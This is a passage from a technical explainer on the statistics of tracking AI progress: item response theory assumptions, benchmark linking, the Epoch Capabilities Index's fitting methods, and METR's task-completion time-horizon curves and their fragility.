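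On that overall scale, which combines 64 benchmarks, Zhu found smaller standard errors for more capable models, the opposite of what saturation would suggest. The median was 0.187 in the least capable fifth and 0.084 in the most capable fifth, mainly because laboratories and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks. However, the statistical model behind this scale assumes the same amount of random error, in logits, for every score. A score near the ceiling therefore counts for as much as one in the middle, and saturation cannot raise the standard errors, a limitation that Zhu acknowledges.

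### The invariance property

The strongest reason to use IRT for a long series is invariance. If the model holds and the item parameters are known, an evaluator can estimate ability with little or no bias from any subset of items, however easy or hard. The usual estimate has a small bias on short tests, which vanishes as the number of items grows.

This follows from the equation for step 2. At a model's true ability, each term $k_{mi} - R\,p_{mi}$ has an expected value of zero, and so does the sum over any subset of items. A harder subset lowers the observed successes, but the expected successes, computed from the known difficulties, fall by the same amount on average.

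Model B in the invented table has a true ability of 1. It solves the easy items (1 to 3) in 28 of 30 runs (93%) and the hard items (4 to 6) in 15 of 30 (50%). With the difficulties known, the easy items give an estimated ability of 0.9 and the hard items give 1.0. The hard items give a smaller standard error (0.39 versus 0.74) because their difficulties are closer to B's ability. Invariance therefore means that any subset of items gives an unbiased estimate, but some subsets can give more precise estimates than others.

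The choice of items must not depend on the runs that the evaluator scores. If someone keeps only the items that B failed in every run, B's score is zero whatever its ability. If the model holds exactly and the evaluator scores fresh runs, choosing items by their difficulty or by earlier runs is harmless.

Researchers already rely on subsets. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models, and reports predicting performance using 1% to 3% of the questions. The prediction is for performance on the same suite of questions, and the items were picked for being informative, so the result doesn't test whether an arbitrary subset would work.

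### Several abilities

The formulas above assume that one number describes everything about a model that affects its results. If success depends on two abilities, say recall and multi-step calculation, the fitted $\theta$ is a blend whose weights depend on the items. An item set with more calculation measures a different blend, and adjusting for item difficulty cannot convert one blend into the other.

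*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found four main dimensions in the results of recent models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. These appear to reflect quantitative modelling, recall, conceptual explanation and judgement about cases, though GPT-5 suggested the labels and the researchers revised them. Takayama and Shimizu looked in each MMLU subject for the single pattern that accounts for the most variation between models. This pattern accounts for 64% of the variation in high school psychology but only 26% in abstract algebra, where a second pattern is more than half as strong as the first. In high school mathematics, 121 of 270 items had a fitted slope of zero. A single ability may therefore summarise some subjects fairly well and others poorly.

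### Item parameters that depend on the models tested

Invariance also requires an item to have the same difficulty and slope for every group of models. When it doesn't, two groups of equal ability have different chances of success on the same item, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. The study across languages found that item parameters shift when the same benchmark is given in another language. Since the statistical models fitted well within each language, poor fit alone probably doesn't explain the shifts.

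*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* tested how much item statistics change with the choice of models, using results from 122 models on 1,000 MMLU-Pro items. The researchers drew 72 models at random with replacement, recomputed each item's statistics, and repeated this 1,000 times. On average, the new values correlated with those from an original sample of 72 models at 0.9916 for difficulty and 0.9732 for discrimination. The researchers also left out each of the 17 developers in turn, and the average correlations with the values from all 122 models were 0.9988 for difficulty and 0.9973 for discrimination. Removing OpenAI's 21 models had the largest effect, but the correlations were still 0.994 and 0.988.

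These results are reassuring about the choice of models within one pool, but less so about a trend over several years. The statistics come from classical test theory, an older and simpler approach that defines an item's difficulty as the tested models' average score on it, and its discrimination as the correlation between the item's score and the score on all other items. Both therefore depend on which models were tested. A correlation also can't detect a shift common to all items. Individual values are still rough, because the standard error of an item's average score was about five percentage points. This barely lowers the correlation, since items range from nearly 0% to 100%. The original 72 models were part of the pool and all date from after June 2024, so the results are little evidence about whether items work the same way for models from 2021 and 2026.

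Zhu's evidence on that question is more direct. He tested whether benchmarks were harder or easier for models from some release years than their estimated abilities predicted. Six of the nine linking benchmarks he could test showed a difference, even after he allowed for ceiling effects. Zhu suspects that newer models trained on some of the questions, but other differences between models from different years could also explain the result. He examined whole benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how many individual items are responsible.

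Even when item parameters are stable, evaluators never know them exactly, because they estimate them from a limited number of models. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, errors in item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models, and errors in ability with the square root of the number of items. More runs of the same model make its score on each item more precise but don't add another model. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, caution that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which psychologists developed these methods. AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and a few dozen models, while school tests have thousands of pupils and perhaps fifty questions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimated item parameters for 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and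 found substantial and varied shortcomings in how well those benchmarks measure ability. Judgments about individual items deserve some caution when they are based on few models.

### Dependence between items

The likelihood multiplies the probabilities for separate items, which is valid only if results are independent once ability is known. Jo and Wilson argue that current AI systems violate this assumption systematically. A change of wording, format, prompt or sampling settings can shift results in a consistent direction, and most benchmarks contain only one phrasing of each question.

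One task in the bAbI benchmark, for example, asks models to deduce which animal a character fears from statements such as that wolves fear mice and Emily is a wolf. The study of item-level data grouped the task's 1,000 items by which models solved them. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, nearly all those with "wolf" into another, and most of those with "mouse" or "cat" into a third. A model that tends to answer "wolf" will get hundreds of items right or wrong together, so the items provide much less evidence about deduction than their number suggests.

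Repeated runs of one model on one item create a similar problem. If the item is unusually easy for that model, it is easy in all ten runs, so treating the runs as independent evidence about ability understates the standard error, as with the pooled runs discussed earlier. Takayama and Shimizu guard against this by treating each item, with all its runs, as one unit when they calculate the uncertainty of an ability. This doesn't cover dependence between different items, or between models that share training data.

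### Combining token probabilities with repeated runs

Since new models are scarce, it is attractive to extract more information from each one. On multiple-choice questions, some providers reveal the probability that a model assigns to every answer option. A pass-or-fail run reduces this to a 0 or a 1. Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response method uses both kinds of data in one 2PL fit. For each cell they add the number of successful runs to the reported probabilities of the correct answer, giving a total $Y$, and let $W$ be the number of runs plus the number of probability readings. A model with three successes in five runs and one reported probability of 0.7 has $Y = 3.7$ and $W = 6$. They then choose the parameters that minimise

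$$\sum_{m,i}\left[W_{mi}\ln\!\left(1+e^{\eta_{mi}}\right) - Y_{mi}\,\eta_{mi}\right], \qquad \eta_{mi} = a_i(\theta_m - b_i)$$

(Their formula also multiplies the slope by 1.702, a common convention that only changes its unit.) With only pass-or-fail data, this is again the binomial likelihood, apart from its sign and a constant. The probabilities can be used in the same expression because the method assumes that both kinds of data have the same expected value, given by the 2PL curve.

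Takayama and Shimizu tested the method on simulated tables, typically with 100 models, 100 items and five readings of each kind (pass-or-fail or probability) per cell. Probabilities vary less than single pass-or-fail results and gave more precise estimates. Starting from 100 models with pass-or-fail data, adding 50 with probabilities improved the item parameters slightly more than adding 100 with pass-or-fail data. Adding a few pass-or-fail models to a sample with probabilities at first made the item parameters worse, because the method gives a noisy result the same weight as a precise one. The size of these effects depends on how much the reported probabilities vary, which Takayama and Shimizu chose rather than measured.

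They then applied the method to MMLU results for 6,544 model entries. Of these, 6,465 had only probabilities, from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, 57 had only pass-or-fail results, from Stanford's evaluation project HELM, and 22 had both. Each source provided one observation per cell, so this application didn't test repeated runs. For the 22 shared models, the HELM results tended to give higher ability estimates, probably because the method assumes that both kinds of data have the same expected value. HELM set the temperature to zero, so a model that assigns 60% probability to the correct option on every question, and less to each alternative, scores 100% in HELM but averages 60% in the probability data. When Takayama and Shimizu counted only whether the most probable option was correct, the average scores from the two sources were much closer.

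Runs sampled at a temperature of 1, with the same prompt and a one-letter answer, should come closer to meeting the assumption. Evaluators still have to rely on pass-or-fail results for models whose providers hide the probabilities, and for many reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and so have no single probability for the correct option.

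## Joining benchmarks into one long series

For many benchmarks, only the average score is public, so researchers can't estimate the difficulty and slope of each question. To join many benchmarks into one series, they usually treat each benchmark as one large item with its own difficulty and slope, and connect the benchmarks through models tested on more than one.

### Linking two benchmarks through shared models

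Linking places two item sets on one scale through models or items they share. Suppose model P scores 73% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. These scores put P's ability about 1 logit above the old benchmark's difficulty and about 1 logit below the new benchmark's, so the new benchmark is about 2 logits harder. If model N took only the new benchmark and scored 50%, its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. N is therefore about 1 logit above P and 2 logits above the old benchmark's difficulty, which gives it an expected score of about 88% on the old benchmark.

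This calculation assumed values for the slopes, which can't be estimated from a single shared model. Suppose model Q also took both benchmarks and scored 88% on the old one and 73% on the new one. P and Q are 1 logit apart on the old benchmark and 2 logits apart on the new one, so the new benchmark's slope is twice the old one's. P is then only half a unit below the new benchmark's difficulty, and the gap between the benchmarks shrinks from 2 units to 1.5. N is half a unit above P instead of one.

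Links also pass on the quirks of the shared models. If the old benchmark happens to suit P, so that P scores 82% instead of 73%, the new benchmark looks 2.5 logits harder. Every model known only from the new benchmark then moves up by half a logit relative to every model known only from the old one. More runs of P wouldn't help, but more shared models would. If each model's quirk on each benchmark has a standard deviation of $s$ logits, and $n$ different models connect each neighbouring pair, the error across a chain of $L$ links is about

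$$s\sqrt{\frac{2L}{n}}$$

With $s = 0.5$ and four shared models per link, the error is 0.35 logits after one link and 0.61 after three. The distance between the first and last models in a long series is therefore less certain than the distance between neighbouring models.

### The first version of the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind linked all the benchmarks simultaneously. They gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. They predicted scores with the 2PL curve from the previous section, so the expected score depends only on $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$.

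The researchers used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI had run five of these benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, under consistent conditions. The other scores came from outside sources, which often tested different models with different supporting software. The researchers set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 to fix the scale's origin and unit. That left 253 unknowns for the 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about five scores per unknown.

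The fit starts with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1. A standard least-squares routine then adjusts them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values (regularization). Without the penalty, the difficulty of a benchmark that every model fails could grow without limit.

The index closely fits most benchmarks that have many scores. The average $R^2$, the share of variation that the predictions account for, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Choosing a different anchor benchmark changed the estimates only slightly. When Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks, the yearly gain mostly fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units, with a central estimate of 0.55.

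They also replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted equally well, with an $R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.864. But on the logistic curve, going from 85% to 95% is three times as large a gain as going from 50% to 60%, while on the straight line the two gains are equal. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) mainly objects that the size of each step on the index comes from the assumed curve, and from the further assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. The essay accepts that another curve would leave the broad picture much the same and would mostly change fine detail, such as the gap between two neighbouring releases.

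### The present Bayesian version

The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and its makers have replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit. The curve is the same, but the fit now produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. For each model, Epoch AI publishes the mean of the capability values, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

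The fit needs a rule for how far actual scores scatter around the predicted score $\mu$. Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu\,\phi_b,\ (1-\mu)\,\phi_b\big), \qquad \phi_b = \frac{1-4\sigma_b^2}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

Each benchmark $b$ has its own amount of noise, $\sigma_b$. A beta distribution with these parameters has a standard deviation of $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at a predicted score of 50%, 4.4 points at 95% and 2 points at 99%. Because the distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, Epoch AI first changes scores of 0 to 0.001 and scores of 1 to 0.999.

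The change gives more weight to scores near the ends of the scale. Under least squares, a score of 95% carries about 4% as much information about capability as a score of 50%, because the curve is flat there. With the beta distribution and $\sigma_b = 0.1$, a score of 95% carries about a quarter as much as a score of 50%. The extra weight is reasonable if high scores scatter less. But the curve rises to 100%, so wrong answer keys on a nearly saturated benchmark could make strong models look weaker than they are.

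A Bayesian fit also needs priors, which state how plausible each value is before the data come in. Epoch AI sets them on a raw scale:

| Quantity | Prior | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Capability $C_m$ | Uniform from −50 to 50 | None |
| Difficulty $D_b$ | Uniform from −50 to 50 | All difficulties sum to 0, which fixes the origin |
| Slope $\alpha_b$ | Log-normal, with a spread learned from the data | The geometric mean is 1, which fixes the unit |
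| Noise $\sigma_b$ | Log-normal, with a typical value and spread learned from the data | Between 0 and 0.5 |

The priors for capability and difficulty are so wide that they hardly influence the result. When a benchmark has few scores, the priors for slope and noise pull its estimates towards those of a typical benchmark. The fit doesn't use release dates, developers or training compute, so it doesn't assume a rising trend in the index.

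A model qualifies only if at least four of its normalized scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because extreme scores alone would leave its position very uncertain. On ARC-AGI, for instance, scores from 0.1% to 1% span 11 index points. The more extreme scores of a qualifying model still count.

Finally, Epoch AI stretches and shifts every plausible set of values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150:

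$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20\,\frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

Because these two anchors have the same values in every set, only the other models have intervals, which show how precisely the fit places each of them compared with the anchors. An error in the raw gap between the anchors most affects the models farthest from them. A model at 170 is one anchor gap above GPT-5. If that gap were 10% wider, the model would score about 168, while a model at 152 would hardly move.

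All the values come from one joint fit, so a new benchmark or new results can shift a model's value even if its own scores haven't changed, as Epoch AI points out. Anyone comparing values published a year apart should take both from the same edition of the index.

### What a benchmark's slope means

WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the two benchmarks of equal difficulty mentioned earlier, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. Epoch AI gives the score it expects at three capability levels:

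| Index value | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A gain of ten index points adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so a developer whose model rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI may have made no more progress than one whose model rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Going from 20% to 80% on benchmark $b$ takes $2\ln 4/\alpha_b$, or about $2.8/\alpha_b$, index points.

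The slope for a single question describes how closely success depends on ability. Ho and colleagues note that the slope for a whole benchmark also reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a model that reaches that level can solve most of them, so the average score rises steeply with ability. The score rises slowly if the tasks range from trivial to very hard.

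### Whole benchmarks against single questions

A mixture of easy and hard questions doesn't produce an exact logistic curve, even when each question follows one. In the first section's invented table, ability rises by 2 logits each year, and the models' total scores are 25, 43 and 55 successes out of 60. If we treat the six items as one benchmark and convert those totals to logits, the gains are 1.26 in the first year and 1.47 in the second. Progress appears to speed up by 16%, although ability rises at a constant rate. This happens because the spread of difficulties flattens the middle of the curve, while near the ceiling only the hardest items still affect the score, so the curve becomes nearly as steep as the curves for those items. The item-level fit in the previous section gave gains of 2.1 and 1.9 logits on the same data.

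The distortion is smaller than the one in the raw averages, and it matters less when a model has scores on several benchmarks that are neither very easy nor very hard for it. But an analyst who sees only the averages can't remove it completely, because different mixtures of questions can produce the same average.

Fitting whole benchmarks also makes the result depend on how items are divided into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight. Suppose a model's score on benchmark X implies a capability of 1 and its score on Y implies a capability of 2, with equal precision. The combined estimate is 1.5. If X is split in half, two scores imply 1 and one implies 2, so the estimate drops to 1.33, although the model's answers have not changed. The Bayesian interval would also narrow, because the likelihood treats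 the two halves as independent evidence.

An item-level fit counts each question once, so splitting a benchmark doesn't change the result. But it has its own weighting problem, because MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions would far outweigh a benchmark of 50 unless the analyst also modelled what questions from the same benchmark have in common. Ho and colleagues chose benchmark averages for their wider coverage, but they regard a version built on individual questions as a promising next step.

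### Best scores and missing scores

When a model had scores under several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning before answering, Ho and colleagues kept the highest one on each benchmark. This is sensible if the index is meant to show the most a model can do, but luck tends to inflate the highest of several noisy scores. With a noise of three percentage points and equal true performance under all settings, the expected maximum is 1.7 points too high for two settings and 3.1 points too high for four. Evaluators can test recent reasoning models at several levels of effort, but most older models lacked this option, so the bias can add slightly to the measured trend.

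Taking the maximum separately on each benchmark can also combine a high-effort result on one test with a low-effort result on another. Anthropic avoids this in its internal variant of the index by fitting each configuration as a separate model and using the one with the highest overall value for its trend line, which also reduces the effect of luck on any one benchmark. The company described this variant in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

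Another problem is that about four fifths of the scores in Ho and colleagues' table are missing. The joint fit accounts for weak models having taken easier benchmarks than strong ones, but it can't correct for a developer that publishes only the results on which a model does better than its general capability would predict. If the differences between actual and predicted performance have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and a developer publishes the five of ten results that are highest relative to prediction, the estimate of the model's ability will be almost 0.4 logits too high. Epoch AI limits this bias by running benchmarks itself and by using independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results.

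Missing data also led Epoch staff to leave out models from before 2023. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, they explained that the few available scores for these models gave noisy estimates. They kept old and largely saturated benchmarks such as GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU, which provide little information about the newest models but help to place the earlier ones.

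The Anthropic variant covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The link between the internal and public results is weak because only a small number of models and evaluations connect them, so Anthropic warns against comparing its values with Epoch AI's. Anthropic also calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could emphasise or play down the strengths of Claude Mythos Preview.

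### Why the newest benchmarks look too hard

Most models score near zero on a new, difficult benchmark. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, because most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

At low scores, the fit tends to overestimate difficulty because least squares penalizes underestimates much more heavily. Suppose a model scores 2% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. If the fit puts the difficulty 2.3 logits too high, the predicted score is 0.2%. If it puts the difficulty 2.3 logits too low, the predicted score is 17% and the squared error is about 70 times as large.

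Slope also makes difficulty harder to estimate, since a low score may mean that a benchmark is far above a model's level or that it is steep and only moderately above it. Suppose a benchmark has a true slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2. A model with a capability of 0.5 scores about 5%. If the fit assumes a typical slope of 1, it needs a difficulty of 3.5 to explain that score. This error would also often overstate difficulty, because newer benchmarks seem to be steeper. In the essay on the y-axis, the estimated slopes of benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times those of earlier ones, or about twice as large without the regularization.

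The error in the slope can also distort the models' estimated capabilities. With the true slope of 2, a rise from 5% to 50% on this benchmark is a gain of 1.5 units, but with an assumed slope of 1 it is counted as a gain of 3. A new leading model may therefore be rated too high if it is the first to do well on a hard benchmark, then drop in later editions when more models reach the steep part of the curve and the slope becomes clear. Its scores on other benchmarks limit this error, provided that it hasn't saturated them, but unsaturated benchmarks are getting harder to find. In Anthropic's fit, most benchmarks were easier than the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which left a wide interval around the model's estimated capability.

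### How much one number leaves out

The main evidence for summarizing a model with a single capability is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs from the same category (such as mathematics or coding) and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. These correlations are partly due to models improving over time. GPT-2 ranks below Claude Opus 4.5 on almost any test, so almost any two benchmarks will rank that pair the same way, even if they would rank two models released in the same month differently.

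The prediction errors show some of the differences between models that a single number misses. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Ho and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than the fit predicted and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They call this weak evidence that the two companies optimize for different skills.

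Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with those already found. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it resembles the index.

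The second component gave positive weight to tasks carried out on a computer, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weight to two vision benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so it was named "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant when compared with components found in random data of the same shape. The analysis also had to fill in missing scores using each model's five nearest neighbours, which tends to make models look more alike than they are.

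Other research hasn't settled how many dimensions there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three underlying abilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found a single general one.

A strong first component doesn't prove that one underlying ability exists. Epoch AI describes one possibility in which a single ability determines success at very different tasks, so improving it raises every score. In another, the skills are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. If the second is closer to the truth, the index could keep rising steadily only while developers kept investing in each skill, and its value would depend more on which skills the benchmarks cover.

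A user can check that dependence with the domain-specific versions of the index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how these keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimate a model's capability from its scores in one domain, such as mathematics. In Epoch AI's example, a model with 160 on mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general value of 160, and less well elsewhere. Adding mathematics benchmarks to the general index would raise this model's value without any change in the model. According to the essay on the y-axis, the mix of benchmarks may also shift with difficulty. If most of the hard benchmarks test coding, a new model that is strong at coding will rise above the earlier trend partly because of that mix.

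A version of the index from 2026 goes further and gives each model $m$ four abilities, $\theta_{m1}$ to $\theta_{m4}$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = c_b + \frac{1-c_b}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)}}$$

Each benchmark has a threshold $d_b$, a fixed guessing floor $c_b$ and four positive weights $a_{bk}$, which set how much each ability counts. The developers of this version wanted to include human test-takers. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single ability score can rank both groups correctly.

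The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks that use tools, and older question-answering tests. A fit with four abilities predicted held-out scores far better than a fit with one. But only 6% of the score table was filled in, and repeated fits produced different sets of abilities unless the developers added two assumptions. They assumed that human experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the one before, by more when more time has passed. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten final fits placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the tool-use ability.

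For the ability measured by the older question-answering tests, the estimates for recent models come from these assumptions, because nobody had run the tests that best define this ability on any leading model. The second assumption also makes the estimates depend on release dates, which Epoch AI deliberately avoids in its index. A trend fitted to the four abilities would therefore partly reflect the assumption that models improve with time, especially where scores are scarce.

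## Using human working time as the difficulty scale

The methods described so far estimate an item's difficulty from the AI models' own results, so their units mean nothing outside the index. METR instead fixes each item's difficulty in advance as the time a skilled human needs to complete it. It can then report a model's ability in minutes or hours also.

### Timing the tasks

The suite METR has used since January 2026 has about 230 items, which METR calls tasks, in about 80 families of similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes. The tasks come from three collections. SWAA has 66 single steps of software work that take from one second to half a minute, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. HCAST has 157 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take from about a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench has five machine learning research problems.

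*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method of measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. For HCAST, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks in the same environment as the AI models, with bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR estimates that ordinary averages would make task lengths about 25% longer. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, as happened for 21 of the 170 tasks in the original suite.

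In RE-Bench, by contrast, people had eight hours to score as high as they could, so METR counts every problem as eight hours long. A model succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Some of these conventions affect the lengths considerably. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Leaving out the failures makes the lengths too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues excluded failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models. For example, the pay scheme encouraged contractors to give up early on hard tasks.

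On the other hand, the contractors don't know the code they work on. On a few real issues from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours of a newcomer's work. If the same factor applied to tasks of every length, it would scale all horizons equally and leave their growth rate unchanged.

What slows people down may not slow a model down. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a set of documents and gave the files and folders meaningless names. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, missed the file because its name said "ARA", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely. This is only one task, but it shows that a task that takes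 people longer can be easier for a model.

### From runs to a horizon

METR typically runs each model eight times on each task, though METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, describes six runs. It scores every run as a success or a failure and fits this curve to each model's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

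Here $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. This is the 2PL curve with $\ln h$ as the ability and $\ln t$ as the difficulty, except that the difficulty is known and the slope varies by model instead of by task. Each fit uses only one model's results, so a new release can't change an older model's horizon, although it can change an older model's score in the Epoch Capabilities Index. However, the fit can't correct the difficulty of a task like the one with the renamed files.

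The fit chooses $h$ and $\beta$ to maximise a weighted log-likelihood:

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}\Big[S_i\ln p_i+(1-S_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big]$$

$S_i$ is the share of runs that succeeded on task $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks has a total weight of four, so it counts more than a single task but much less than 16 unrelated ones. Dropping these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

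Solving the curve for the length at which a model succeeds with probability $q$ gives the horizon at any success rate:

$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $q = 50\%$ the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is $h$. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4. For a model with $h$ = 12 hours and $\beta$ = 0.6, the 80% horizon is $12 \times (1/4)^{1/0.6}$, or 1.2 hours. With a slope of 0.9 it would be 2.6 hours. (The values 12 and 0.6 are close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026.)

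Both horizons come from the same two numbers, so they aren't independent measurements. METR points out that a model that improves only on long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its fitted curve becomes flatter.

### The bootstrap interval

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third of them, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed third was 50%, the intraclass correlation was about 0.67, and unlimited runs per task would reduce the variance of its average score on these tasks by only a third compared with one run per task, because most of the variance comes from which tasks are in the suite.

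METR's confidence intervals allow for this through a hierarchical bootstrap. Each repetition draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task. It then recomputes the weights and refits the curve. The original study used 10,000 repetitions. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

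Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this suggests. A bootstrap sample with many easy tasks raises every model's horizon, so Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon. However, the bootstrap can't detect bias in how METR chose the task families, and it assumes that the task lengths and the shape of the curve are correct.

### Why the estimate becomes fragile near the longest tasks

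The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from the estimate divided by about 2.3 to the estimate multiplied by about 5.5. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and on a curve with $h$ = 12 hours and $\beta$ = 0.6, the predicted success rate at 30 hours is still 37%. Very few results show how the model's success falls off beyond its horizon, so the fit extrapolates this from shorter tasks. METR has warned on its page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

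A flat slope also turns small differences in performance into large differences in the horizon. At $\beta$ = 0.6, raising the success rate from 50% to 60% on tasks near the horizon adds 0.4 logits, which multiplies the horizon by $e^{0.4/0.6}$, or about two. If the suite had 20 tasks of about that length, solving two more of them would be enough to roughly double the horizon.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that shows how much the slope matters. The fit had included a penalty on $\beta^2$, which made every curve slightly too flat. Suppose a strong model solves 80% of one-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 7.2 hours if the slope is 0.7 and 10.1 hours if the slope is 0.6. For a weak model that solves 20% of them, the same change in slope lowers the horizon from 8.3 to 6 minutes. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less,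 so the mistake had exaggerated the gap between old and new models.

Later that month, METR published a study of how other choices affect the horizons. In one test, it changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this change could only raise the model's scores, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure on a task at 50%. When a model occasionally fails a very easy task, the whole fitted curve therefore becomes flatter, which lowers the predicted success rate on easy tasks, and the 50% point moves to longer tasks. Without these failures, the slope can rise from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

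### Other curves

METR tried eleven alternatives to the standard fit. One multiplies every prediction by 0.995 to allow for a model occasionally failing even trivial tasks. Some use curves with thicker tails or minimise squared errors, which reduces the influence of surprising failures. Others smooth the observed success rates without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 among reasonable methods and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, by as much as 35%, and many raised the 80% horizon.

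To compare the methods, METR removed one task family at a time from a model's results, refitted the curve and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models predicted them best, whether METR measured errors by likelihood or squared differences. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

With the shared slope, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 8 hours 20 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 36 minutes (both calculated from percentages in METR's study). The ratio is about five, within the range of four to six that Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models. The standard fit gives a ratio of about ten, which is a reason to suspect that it makes the curve for Opus 4.6 too flat and its 50% horizon too long. The prediction test can't determine whether it does, because the test covers only tasks in the suite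 and provides little evidence about performance on tasks longer than 30 hours.

### Public and private tasks

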